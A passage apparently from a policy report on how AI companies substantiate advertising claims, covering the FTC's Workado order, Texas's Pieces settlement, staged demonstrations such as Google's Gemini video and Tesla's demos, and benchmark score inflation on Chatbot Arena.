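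Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool for independent testing. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Only the FTC can demand to see Workado's evidence, so customers will have to trust that it exists. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order has no such duty, but one of its definitions still refers by title to a provision on a "public statement", so the FTC may have dropped it late in drafting.

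### Pieces Technologies and an undefined error rate

In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over an advertised error rate that few readers could have interpreted. Pieces sold hospitals an AI system that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI system produces.

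Texas alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate", which Pieces denied. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. Texas had a weaker public case than the FTC had against Workado, where published tests contradicted the advertisement.

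The settlement's most useful term requires Pieces, for five years, to clearly disclose what any advertised measure of its AI's output means and how it calculated the figure (Hogan Lovells, *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health*). Pieces may instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

How a company defines its error rate can change what the figure means to a hospital. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would come to about 54 bad summaries. But if the company counted individual statements, and each summary contained fifty, the same advertised rate would allow about 2,700 bad summaries. The definition of "severe" matters just as much.

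Such a low rate is also hard to prove. If reviewers check n independent outputs and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support "less than 1 per 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes per output, this would take clinicians 25,000 hours. A company that hasn't done a review of roughly that size should advertise a less impressive number.

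Pieces must also tell customers in writing what the product is for, what kinds of data and models went into it, and which risks and misuses the company knows about or could reasonably discover. Pieces paid no penalty. But if it breaks the agreement, Texas can use the breach as prima facie evidence that it violated the state's consumer law, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Such evidence is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it.

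### What could stand in for the approved label

The documentation that Pieces must give its customers resembles part of a drug label. The largest difference from drugs is that no regulator has to approve this documentation, and most AI companies don't have to provide anything like it.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute attributed much of the FDA's power to its control over which drugs reach the market, a control that gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence. AI developers in the United States can generally release a model without a regulator's approval.

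An AI company could file a *capability statement* with a regulator or an independent registry before advertising. The statement would list the product and version, the tasks it can do, the test results and the known limits. A reviewer could then compare advertisements with the statement, much as the FDA compares drug advertisements with drug labels. But because the company would write the statement and nobody would approve it, it could be too vague for any advertisement to contradict. The registry would therefore have to require numbers and conditions.

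Treating the model report as the label would need no new paperwork, because large developers already publish these reports. A rule could forbid advertising that goes beyond the report. But model reports mostly cover benchmarks and dangerous abilities, and are unlikely to mention booking hotels. Many products also come from companies that build on someone else's model, as Workado did. Developers might respond by making their reports vaguer, which would hurt the researchers and legislators who rely on them.

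The FTC already uses claim-by-claim proof, in which a company keeps evidence for each claim and hands it over when an investigator asks. This works for any product or claim, but the public never sees the evidence, and an investigator may not ask for it until long after customers have paid.

A drug label covers only the uses for which the company provided evidence. An AI developer could likewise file evidence only for the uses it advertises. This weakens the objection, raised by critics of the drug model, that general-purpose AI has too many uses for any label to cover. The objection is strongest when a developer advertises every use at once, with a slogan such as "Ask it anything".

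Critics also object that the models change too often. A new version may do better on most tasks and worse on a few, so last month's test may overstate or understate what the product can do now. Developers can rerun automated tests with every release, but they can't repeat a year-long hospital study each time. A capability statement should therefore name the version and lapse after a significant change, unless the company retests or shows that the change doesn't affect the claim. The Workado order is a partial precedent for this rule, because it requires evidence for each repetition of a claim.

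The best arrangement is probably to require proof of every claim, plus a short public capability statement for claims where an error could harm someone's health or cause them to lose their job or a lot of money. Model reports can supply evidence for both, but they are a poor substitute for the public statement.

### A tiered standard

The FTC's six factors are flexible, which makes it hard for a company to know in advance what evidence will satisfy them. The tiers below are a proposal for more definite standards and are not current law.

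| Claim | Example | Evidence to hold |
|---|---|---|
| It works in this setting | "Books round trips for one traveler" | Tests of the current version on tasks drawn from that setting, counting every attempt |
| It beats a rival | "Books more trips correctly than Brand X" | Both products on the same tasks, each with suitable tools and settings, and a gap too large to be luck |
| It replaces an expert | "Does the work of a travel agent" | Comparison with people who normally do the job, using their normal aids, followed by a trial in real work |
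| It is safe | "Safe to give your credit card" | Enough tests to detect rare failures, deliberate attempts to cause harm, and outside review |

A claim that falls into several tiers needs the evidence required for each. No tier requires a set number of studies, for the reasons the court gave in POM's case.

A fairly small test can be enough for the first tier if the claim is modest. If a later version of the travel assistant completed 38 of 40 bookings, the 95 percent confidence interval for its completion rate would run from about 83 to 99 percent. That result would support the claim "usually books the trip" but not "books 95 percent of trips".

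Comparing two models takes a larger sample than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. If one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 50 of a separate 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the model with the higher score could be slightly worse. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task usually narrows the interval.

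A claim that a product can replace an expert covers more than giving the right answer. Experts also notice when a question is badly posed, ask for missing information and take responsibility for mistakes. A company that has tested only its product's answers should claim only that the product answers questions well.

Safety claims need the most evidence because the failures that matter may be rare. Forty bookings without a fraudulent payment would still be consistent with a fraud rate as high as about 7 percent. The same tier should cover a developer's statement that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because it reassures people in the way a safety claim does. The developer should have to show that its testers tried as hard to draw out the ability as a capable and determined user would.

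### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 that shows how much a comparison depends on the conditions for the losing side. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the results for 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

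| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | MAI-DxO's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | |
| Doctors without reference materials | 22% | 3.8 |
| Doctors with textbooks and web search | 36% | 2.3 |

When doctors could use textbooks and a search engine, the AI's advantage fell from 3.8 times to 2.3 times, although its own score stayed the same. The comparison with references is fairer because doctors can look things up at work, and including it makes the 2026 study a clear improvement on Microsoft's comparison a year earlier. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of an earlier version, advertised a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. Those physicians had worked without colleagues or references, a limit that Microsoft acknowledged, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’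 in Healthcare*.

News outlets still had two multiples to choose from. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, used the cautious one, "more than twice as accurate", and specified generalists in the headline. The Korean report's headline translates roughly as "Better than a doctor", and its subheading describes the system as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors for both rare diseases and emergencies. But on the emergency cases the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent, a ratio of 1.7.

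The choice of doctors matters as much as their aids, and all of these doctors were generalists. In a hospital, specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the study did not include them. The result therefore supports the claim that the system outperforms generalists on these simulated cases, but not that it could replace the people who would normally make the diagnosis.

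A hospital thinking of buying MAI-DxO would also want to see how doctors who use the system compare with doctors who don't, since few hospitals would let it work alone, and how MAI-DxO compares with an ordinary AI model. The Chinese report attributes much of the system's improvement to the underlying models and some to Microsoft's coordination. If a hospital could get most of the benefit from the model alone, the system's advantage over doctors would be a poor reason to pay extra for the coordination.

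EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until those results arrive, the evidence reaches the second tier and part of the third. Microsoft nevertheless titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which suggests much more than this evidence supports.

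### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

Even a fair comparison on benchmarks may not tell a buyer which AI system will do a job better. Suppose two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks. A research firm then gives both models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. One model averages 80 percent and the other 60.

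The developer of the weaker model could truthfully advertise that its model matches the rival on the index, but could not use the index to claim that the two are equally good at research work. The rival's developer could say that its model "did better on one firm's research tasks", but perhaps not that it is "better for research", because the firm is one employer with particular needs.

The averages could also mislead buyers. If the graders gave partial credit, the better model could have scored 80 percent on every task without meeting the firm's standard on any of them, yet a buyer might think it completed four tasks in five. In that case, its developer would have no basis for claiming it is "as good as an employee", however far ahead of its rival it was.

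## Making and judging a demonstration

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced Gemini, a family of AI models that work with images as well as text, and posted a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person sits at a table and talks with the model, which answers aloud. The person draws a squiggle that turns into a duck, and Gemini comments on each new line. Gemini tracks a ball of paper as the person shuffles three cups. From a few silent hand gestures, it identifies the game of rock, paper, scissors almost at once. The video had a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch.

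None of these conversations took place as shown. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google confirmed making the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Its staff filmed the hands and typed questions about still frames from the film. They then picked the best exchanges and edited them together with a synthesized voice, according to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*.

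Google published many of the real prompts on the day of the launch. In *How it's Made*, a post on Google's developer blog, Chen (2023) walks through several of the scenes.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Gemini recognizes the game from silent gestures | Showed it three stills together and typed "Hint: it's a game" |
| Cups | Gemini tracks the ball by watching | Typed the instructions, worked through two swaps as examples, then showed stills of a third |
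| Planets | Gemini corrects the order of three drawings | Told it to consider the distance from the sun |
| Map | Gemini invents a guessing game | Typed the rules, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

The hints made a difference. When Chen showed Gemini the picture of the fist alone, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen also admits that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball, especially when the person swapped two empty cups.

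Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot, defended the video as "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The responses seem genuine. The prompts are more doubtful, because TechCrunch noticed that the voice in the planets scene asks only whether the order is correct and leaves out the typed hint about the sun. Oriol Vinyals, a research head at Google DeepMind, later posted a version in which Gemini succeeded without that hint, although the model's instructions described it as an expert on planets.

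Kelley Drye describes what Google disclosed and where. The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout." Below the video, behind a "more" button, Google wrote that it had cut the wait before each answer and shortened Gemini's replies. A link beside that note led to Chen's post. A viewer who never pressed the button learned that Google had trimmed the video, but not that Gemini had been given photographs or that nobody had spoken to it.

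As part of its routine monitoring, NAD opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to speech and video, and how quickly. In September 2024 Google agreed to unlist the video, so it would not appear in search results, and not to post it on other channels. The video stayed up next to the blog post. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), NAD did not review the claims on their merits, so it never decided whether the video misled anyone.

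Kelley Drye adds that NAD had no concern about people who saw the video alongside the post. That seems generous, since the post corrects the impression only for people who read it, and by then the video had been public for nine months.

### The sandpaper test

The closest legal precedent concerns three one-minute television commercials that Colgate-Palmolive ran in 1959 for its shaving cream, Rapid Shave. The FTC was just turning its attention to television. *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!*, a paper on the advertising industry of the time, reports that news of rigged quiz shows broke in 1958. FTC officials said that letters about deceptive television advertising then rose from about 20 a month to about 1,000.

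In the commercials, an announcer promises to prove the cream's "super-moisturizing power" on "tough, dry sandpaper". A hand spreads the lather and a razor immediately shaves a clean strip through it. The announcer says, "It was apply . . . soak . . . and off in a stroke." In one part, a man shaves his face on one half of the screen while a hand shaves the sandpaper on the other.

The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (Warren, 1965), real sandpaper of that type needed about 80 minutes of soaking before it could be shaved. The FTC's *In the Matter of Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (1961) records that every attempt to shave coarse sandpaper in the hearing room soon after lathering failed. An abrasives expert had also tried soaking it for one to three minutes, without success.

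The FTC's hearing examiner nevertheless dismissed the complaint. The cream could eventually shave sandpaper, so the examiner saw only harmless exaggeration. The advertisers also had a practical excuse for using plexiglass, because real sandpaper looked like plain colored paper on television at the time.

The FTC overruled the examiner in December 1961 and found two deceptions, one about how fast the cream worked and one about the plexiglass. Colgate argued that the word "soak" had told viewers about the wait. But the pauses around the word lasted no more than a second, and even the commissioners, who knew to listen for it, did not get the impression of a delay.

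A federal appeals court agreed with the FTC about the speed but not about the plexiglass. It thought the FTC's order would outlaw every prop on television. The FTC wrote a narrower order, but the court rejected that too, reasoning that a commercial does not deceive anyone if it accurately shows what the product can do.

The Supreme Court then considered only the plexiglass. Colgate no longer disputed that it had misrepresented the speed, so the Court did not rule on the missing 80 minutes. Citing its decision as a ruling against cutting out waiting time is therefore a mistake, although the FTC and the appeals court both condemned the cut.

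The Court accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials told viewers three things:

1. Rapid Shave can shave sandpaper.
2. Someone has carried out an experiment that confirms this.
3. The viewer is watching that experiment.

The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the cream worked and that an experiment had confirmed it. That left only the message that viewers were watching the experiment, which was clearly false. The justices held that the hidden plexiglass was a material deception in itself. The vote was 7–2, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate Palmolive Co. et al*.

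Colgate had argued that buyers care whether a product works, not how a company films it. Chief Justice Earl Warren compared Colgate's filmed demonstration to an invented celebrity endorsement or testing agency's certificate. The law already forbids a company to invent these, even for a good product, because the company is telling buyers that they can rely on something besides its own word. Colgate had likewise told viewers that they could rely on their own eyes.

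The ruling allows ordinary props. Actors in a commercial may eat mashed potato that looks like ice cream, since nobody offers the potato as evidence. But if the announcer invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves, the potato becomes a fake test. Warren did not accept the difficulty of filming sandpaper as an excuse. He wrote that if a company cannot truthfully show a simulated demonstration on television, television is not suited to that kind of commercial.

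### Would the Gemini video pass?

The two cases are quite similar. Colgate used real shaving cream on a fake surface, and Google used a real model that appeared to respond to live speech and video but had actually been given typed questions and still images.

The message that Gemini could do these things was partly true. *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Gemini had the underlying abilities but that the voice interaction did not exist. Google had also run tests, though on an easier task than the one on screen. The message that viewers were watching those tests was false, and after Colgate, the fact that the model's answers were real is no defense.

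Google invited viewers to trust what they saw in the video, although it could reply that it never offered the video as proof. Colgate's announcer used the word "prove", while Google said that it wanted to inspire developers. But a "hands-on" normally means that someone is using the actual product. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

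Google's stronger argument is that it disclosed its method. The Court condemned the *undisclosed* use of plexiglass, and Google had publicly described its method on the day of the launch. The main question would probably be whether a link behind a "more" button counts as disclosure, and NAD's later decision against Apple suggests that it would not. The FTC would also have to show that the false impression was likely to affect a choice about the product. That would be easier to show for developers deciding whether to build on Gemini than for people who watched out of curiosity.

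### Seven ways to mislead with real footage

The simplest edit is to cut out waiting time. The Rapid Shave commercials reduced 80 minutes to about a second. With AI products, the wait often determines what the product is good for. A model that replies in one second can hold a conversation, while one that takes thirty seconds to give the same reply is closer to email. Google's note about "latency" was accurate but gave no figure, so viewers could not tell which kind of model they were seeing.

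Faster playback has a similar effect and is harder to notice, because no footage is missing. The BBC said Google had sped up Gemini's responses, although Google's own wording could equally mean that it cut the pauses. The difference matters more with robots. If a robot takes ten minutes to fold a shirt and the company plays the film at ten times normal speed, the robot will look fast, and it will also look steady because small hesitations and wobbles disappear.

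Hidden human control makes a machine look autonomous. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots danced, served guests and chatted with them. Reporters later found that people had been operating the robots remotely for much of this, according to *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, an entry on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that catalogs corporate controversies. An executive at the chipmaker Nvidia replied that remote operation is itself technically impressive. That is a fair comment on the robot's body, but a guest who thinks the robot is holding the conversation is mistaken about its software.

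Viewers often cannot tell whether a robot in a video is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026 for a statement on this. Three had one, all from the company Figure. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. A missing label does not show that a person was controlling the robot. Unitree's launch post for its newest robot, for example, drew 14.7 million impressions on the social network X and had no such label, though the company labeled another post "Fully Autonomous".

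In a rehearsed or pre-mapped setting, a system can succeed by means it could not use elsewhere. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through traffic and parking itself. The opening text included the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." In a 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company had made the video. The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot 2016 video pre mapped traffic lights* reports that the car followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped in 3D, while customers' cars relied on cameras and sensors. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* adds that the car in the video stopped at a red light and pulled away at a green one, which the system Tesla had deployed could not do.

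Elluswamy testified that Tesla wanted the video "to portray what was possible to build into the system" (Fortune, 2023), not to show what customers could get in 2016. A company may make a film about what it hopes to build, but this video's opening text was in the present tense, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself."

Choosing the best takes is probably the most common of the seven, since it needs no trickery. Google did it with Gemini, and Tesla did it too. Fortune reports that Tesla's car made mistakes on test runs along the route and crashed into a fence, none of which Tesla mentioned. Boing Boing (2023) adds that human drivers intervened to take control. If they did so only on practice runs, this is another case of discarded takes, but if they did so on the drive in the video, the opening text was false.

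When AI agents write software, there is a particular risk that people will repair it after the recording. Suppose a company films a team of agents building an online shop overnight. In the morning the checkout page doesn't work, and two engineers spend three days fixing it. The company then posts the overnight footage, followed by a shot of a customer buying shoes. Both clips are real, but viewers will credit the agents with the engineers' work. A phrase such as "built by AI in one night" should describe the software as it was at the end of that night.

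The last way is to show something people cannot yet use. Google filmed its video with Gemini Ultra, according to Assembly, and did not plan to release that model until the following year. Viewers who then opened Google's chatbot got the weaker Gemini Pro, which Robison compares to OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. TechCrunch complained that the video did not identify the model. Chen handled this better in the blog post by stating that Gemini's ability to reply with pictures would not be ready in the first version.

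### The arithmetic of takes

The travel company filmed forty attempts to get its video, but a somewhat more reliable product would need far fewer. If a system succeeds one time in five, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. With fourteen attempts, the chance is over 95 percent.

A viewer learns less from a successful video if the company picked it from several attempts. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether an assistant is good, succeeding 90 percent of the time, or bad, succeeding only 20 percent of the time. If the company films a single attempt and has promised to post it whatever happens, a success is 4.5 times as likely from the good assistant as from the bad one (0.9 ÷ 0.2), so the video is useful evidence. If the company posts the best of ten attempts, the good assistant will almost certainly produce a success, and the bad one will do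 so 89 percent of the time. A success is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the good assistant, though the buyer might see the same footage as in the first case.

A montage of selected takes is more misleading than a single selected take. Suppose a video has six scenes, each showing a task the system completes one time in five. If the attempts are independent, its chance of completing all six in one continuous run is 0.2^6, or 1 in 15,625. A crew that films each scene separately needs five takes per scene on average, or thirty in total, which it could film in an afternoon.

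The same arithmetic applies to a reassuring video. A developer that wants to persuade legislators that its model is bad at breaking into computers could film the model failing. A model that succeeds at this four times in five has the same chance, about 89 percent, of failing at least once in ten takes.

A company needs many more attempts to show that a product is reliable than to make a video of it working. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, the company needs about 60 successes in a row, by the same 3/n rule that applies to Pieces's error rate. The exact number is 59, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If one attempt fails, the company needs 93 attempts in total.

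The company has to set the number of attempts beforehand. If it restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually get 59 successes in a row, even from a product that fails exactly 5 percent of the time. This takes about 390 attempts on average. Advertising that streak as "59 out of 59" would be choosing the best take on a larger scale.

The attempts must also resemble what customers will do, and Workado's tests did not. Fifty-nine drives without a failure along one mapped route would be good evidence of how a self-driving car performs on that route, but poor evidence of how it would perform in the next town.

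A company cannot discard takes in a live demonstration that it announced in advance, though it can still rehearse. An audience can learn more if someone outside the company chooses the task on the spot, or draws it from a long list that the company published beforehand. The system will fail some of these tasks publicly, which is presumably why companies seldom let outsiders choose.

### Do viewers expect editing?

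One could argue that viewers make allowances because they know companies edit their videos. TechCrunch called the Gemini video "fake" but partly agreed. It said nobody would have minded if Google had opened with "This is a stylized representation of interactions our researchers tested", because people expect such videos to be half aspiration. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* notes that most product demonstrations are pieced together from clips and hide flaws, but argues that this doesn't excuse Google.

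Viewers who allow for some editing still cannot guess which edits a company has made. Someone who assumes that Google cut a few pauses will not assume that it replaced the film with photographs. A TechCrunch reporter who watches such videos for a living read the note about latency, took it to mean that Google had skipped "a hesitation here and an overlong answer there", and came away more impressed with Google than before. The partial disclosure may even have made things worse by suggesting that Google had listed everything it changed.

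Relying on viewers' suspicion also hurts honest companies. If everyone discounts every demonstration by half, a company that films one unedited attempt gets half the credit it deserves and has a reason to start editing. The FTC raised a related concern in 1961, that Colgate's dishonest advertising might have taken sales from rival shaving creams.

A company does not need to disclose edits that would not change anyone's mind, such as cutting the part where the presenter logs in or brightening the picture. Colgate's distinction between a prop and a proof is a good guide. A company needs to disclose an edit if it alters what the audience is supposed to be judging.

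### A disclosure checklist

The checklist below is a proposal, and it uses materiality to decide what belongs on screen.

| Item | What to state | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Real time taken; playback speed if faster than normal | On screen, whenever speed is part of the appeal or the wait would affect use |
| Attempts | Successes and total attempts, including discarded takes | On screen |
| Human help | Remote control, interventions, and repairs before or after filming | On screen, during the scene concerned |
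| Prompts | Whether the system received the same input that viewers see and hear | Differences and hints on screen; full text behind a link |
| Version | Exact model, settings and date | Behind a link, unless customers get a different model |
| Availability | What people can use today, and where | On screen, if any feature shown is missing from the current product |

The company should show the number of attempts on screen even when it is flattering. Otherwise, viewers would have to be misled a few times before they learned to treat a missing number as a bad one. If the demonstration was rehearsed or its setting was mapped in advance, the company should add a line under "Human help", because that preparation was done by people. For Tesla's demonstration, "Tesla mapped this route in advance" would have been enough.

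These disclosures can be short. If the booking took 11 minutes, the travel company could print "2 of 40 attempts succeeded. Waiting time cut from 11 minutes." Google could have opened its video with "Simulated conversation. Gemini answered typed questions about still photos. Model not yet released." The video would also have needed a count of attempts for each scene. Chen's post mentions failures in the cup game but doesn't say how many there were.

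## Reporting and judging benchmark results

A benchmark score can mislead because the developer decides which model takes the test, how many tries and how much computing power it gets, and which scores go into the launch table. Misleading people with a score still seems harder than with a video, because the number of questions is usually part of the result. If a model scores 70 percent on 500 questions, anyone can work out that it failed 150.

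Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as s = q + ξ + ε/B. Here q is the model's real quality, ξ is bias, an error that pushes the score in a predictable direction, and ε/B is random noise, which shrinks as the benchmark becomes more valid (a larger B). Repeating the test can average out the noise but not the bias. A developer who runs several tests and publishes only the highest score turns noise into bias, because noise has usually raised the highest score.

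### Raising a score without improving the model

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70 percent, and gives them all a 500-question test. The standard error, or the typical size of the chance error in one score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), about 2 points. The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so a developer who publishes only the best score can expect to report about 73 percent, 3 points too high. Readers can't detect this from error bars, because a 95 percent interval around 73 runs from about 69 to 77 and looks ordinary.

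The gain is usually smaller in practice because the variants all face the same questions and tend to fail the same hard ones, so their errors are not fully independent. The developer can avoid the bias altogether by choosing a variant on half the questions and reporting its score on the other half. This raises the standard error to about 2.9 points, which is an acceptable increase.

Extra attempts can add far more than 3 points to a score. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.7^8) of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Counting any success can be a fair measure for programming, where a user can often run the code to see which attempt works. It is less suitable for tax questions, where a user may have no idea which of the eight answers is right.

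A stricter rule can lower the score just as sharply. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites Mehta's finding that an AI agent's performance can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it must succeed on all eight runs. If the runs were independent, the second figure would be under 2 percent (0.6^8). The agent must have found some tasks reliably easy and others reliably hard, so extra tries would also help it less than the formula predicts. Readers can't work out one of these scores from another, so a developer that publishes an eight-try score should also publish the one-try score.

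Tools and computing budget are harder to reduce to a formula. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, cost $26,000 even at its most efficient setting. A customer who pays a few cents per question does not get that performance, and few outsiders can afford to check it.

A developer can also report only the parts of a benchmark on which its model did well. Suppose a 500-question benchmark covers ten subjects with 50 questions each, and a model's true accuracy is 70 percent in every subject. The standard error for each subject is about 6.5 points, so the model will score about 80 percent in its best subject through luck alone.

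Choosing which benchmarks to report can also make a model look better than it is. If two equally good models take twenty benchmarks and never tie, each has about a 98 percent chance of winning at least six. A developer can then publish a launch table with only six benchmarks that its model won.

Models are also better at some tasks than others, so a developer can choose favorable benchmarks without relying on luck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicted each model's scores from its general ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Each company could truthfully advertise the benchmark that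 favors its models.

When a developer compares its own carefully prepared score with an outsider's score for a rival's model, the difference may come from a weaker setup in the rival's test. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give an example from 2023. Google's paper on Gemini reported 71.8 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, while outside researchers got 65.2 percent. Both used five worked examples in the prompt. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so luck cannot explain a gap of more than 6 points, and something else in the testing must have differed.

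A bar chart can exaggerate a small difference between scores. If one model scores 72 and another 70, starting the vertical axis at 68 makes the first bar twice as tall as the second.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates strength from pairwise contests, much as chess ratings do. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

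Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. They counted another 16 from Meta on the site's separate image leaderboard.

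A developer could see how each variant scored and release the one it liked best, while the other scores stayed private. Everyone agrees that this biases the result upward, but they disagree about how much.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, uses a simulation to estimate how much a developer's score rises when it tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best result. Its figures conflict. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena, the company that ran the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width, and that this width determined the answer. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

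LMArena's number is plausible for identical models. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should gain roughly 14 points through luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, states that they simulated identical submissions, but developers submit variants that differ, and choosing the best of those can raise a score by more.

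LMArena regards the extra gain as legitimate because it comes from finding a better model. That is fair if the developer releases the winning variant and voters' preferences match customers' needs, but voters may simply prefer a chattier model.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena objected that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since the intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, and the scores of two equal models would then differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise.

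Two versions of a larger model that the researchers submitted scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap slightly, so some of the gap may be luck.

Developers can also gain from frequent testing because they receive the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30 percent. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the live site.

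Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides also disagree about access to testing. LMArena says any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew this.

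LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. This answer disappointed the programmer Simon Willison because it did not address the unreleased variants, whose unpublished scores would show outsiders how often a company's attempts fail.

Arena's operators have since changed some of their rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, a model that a developer tested in private gets only a "preliminary" score until it receives enough votes after its release. This removes most of the advantage of choosing a variant that scored well by luck. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score.

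### Llama 4

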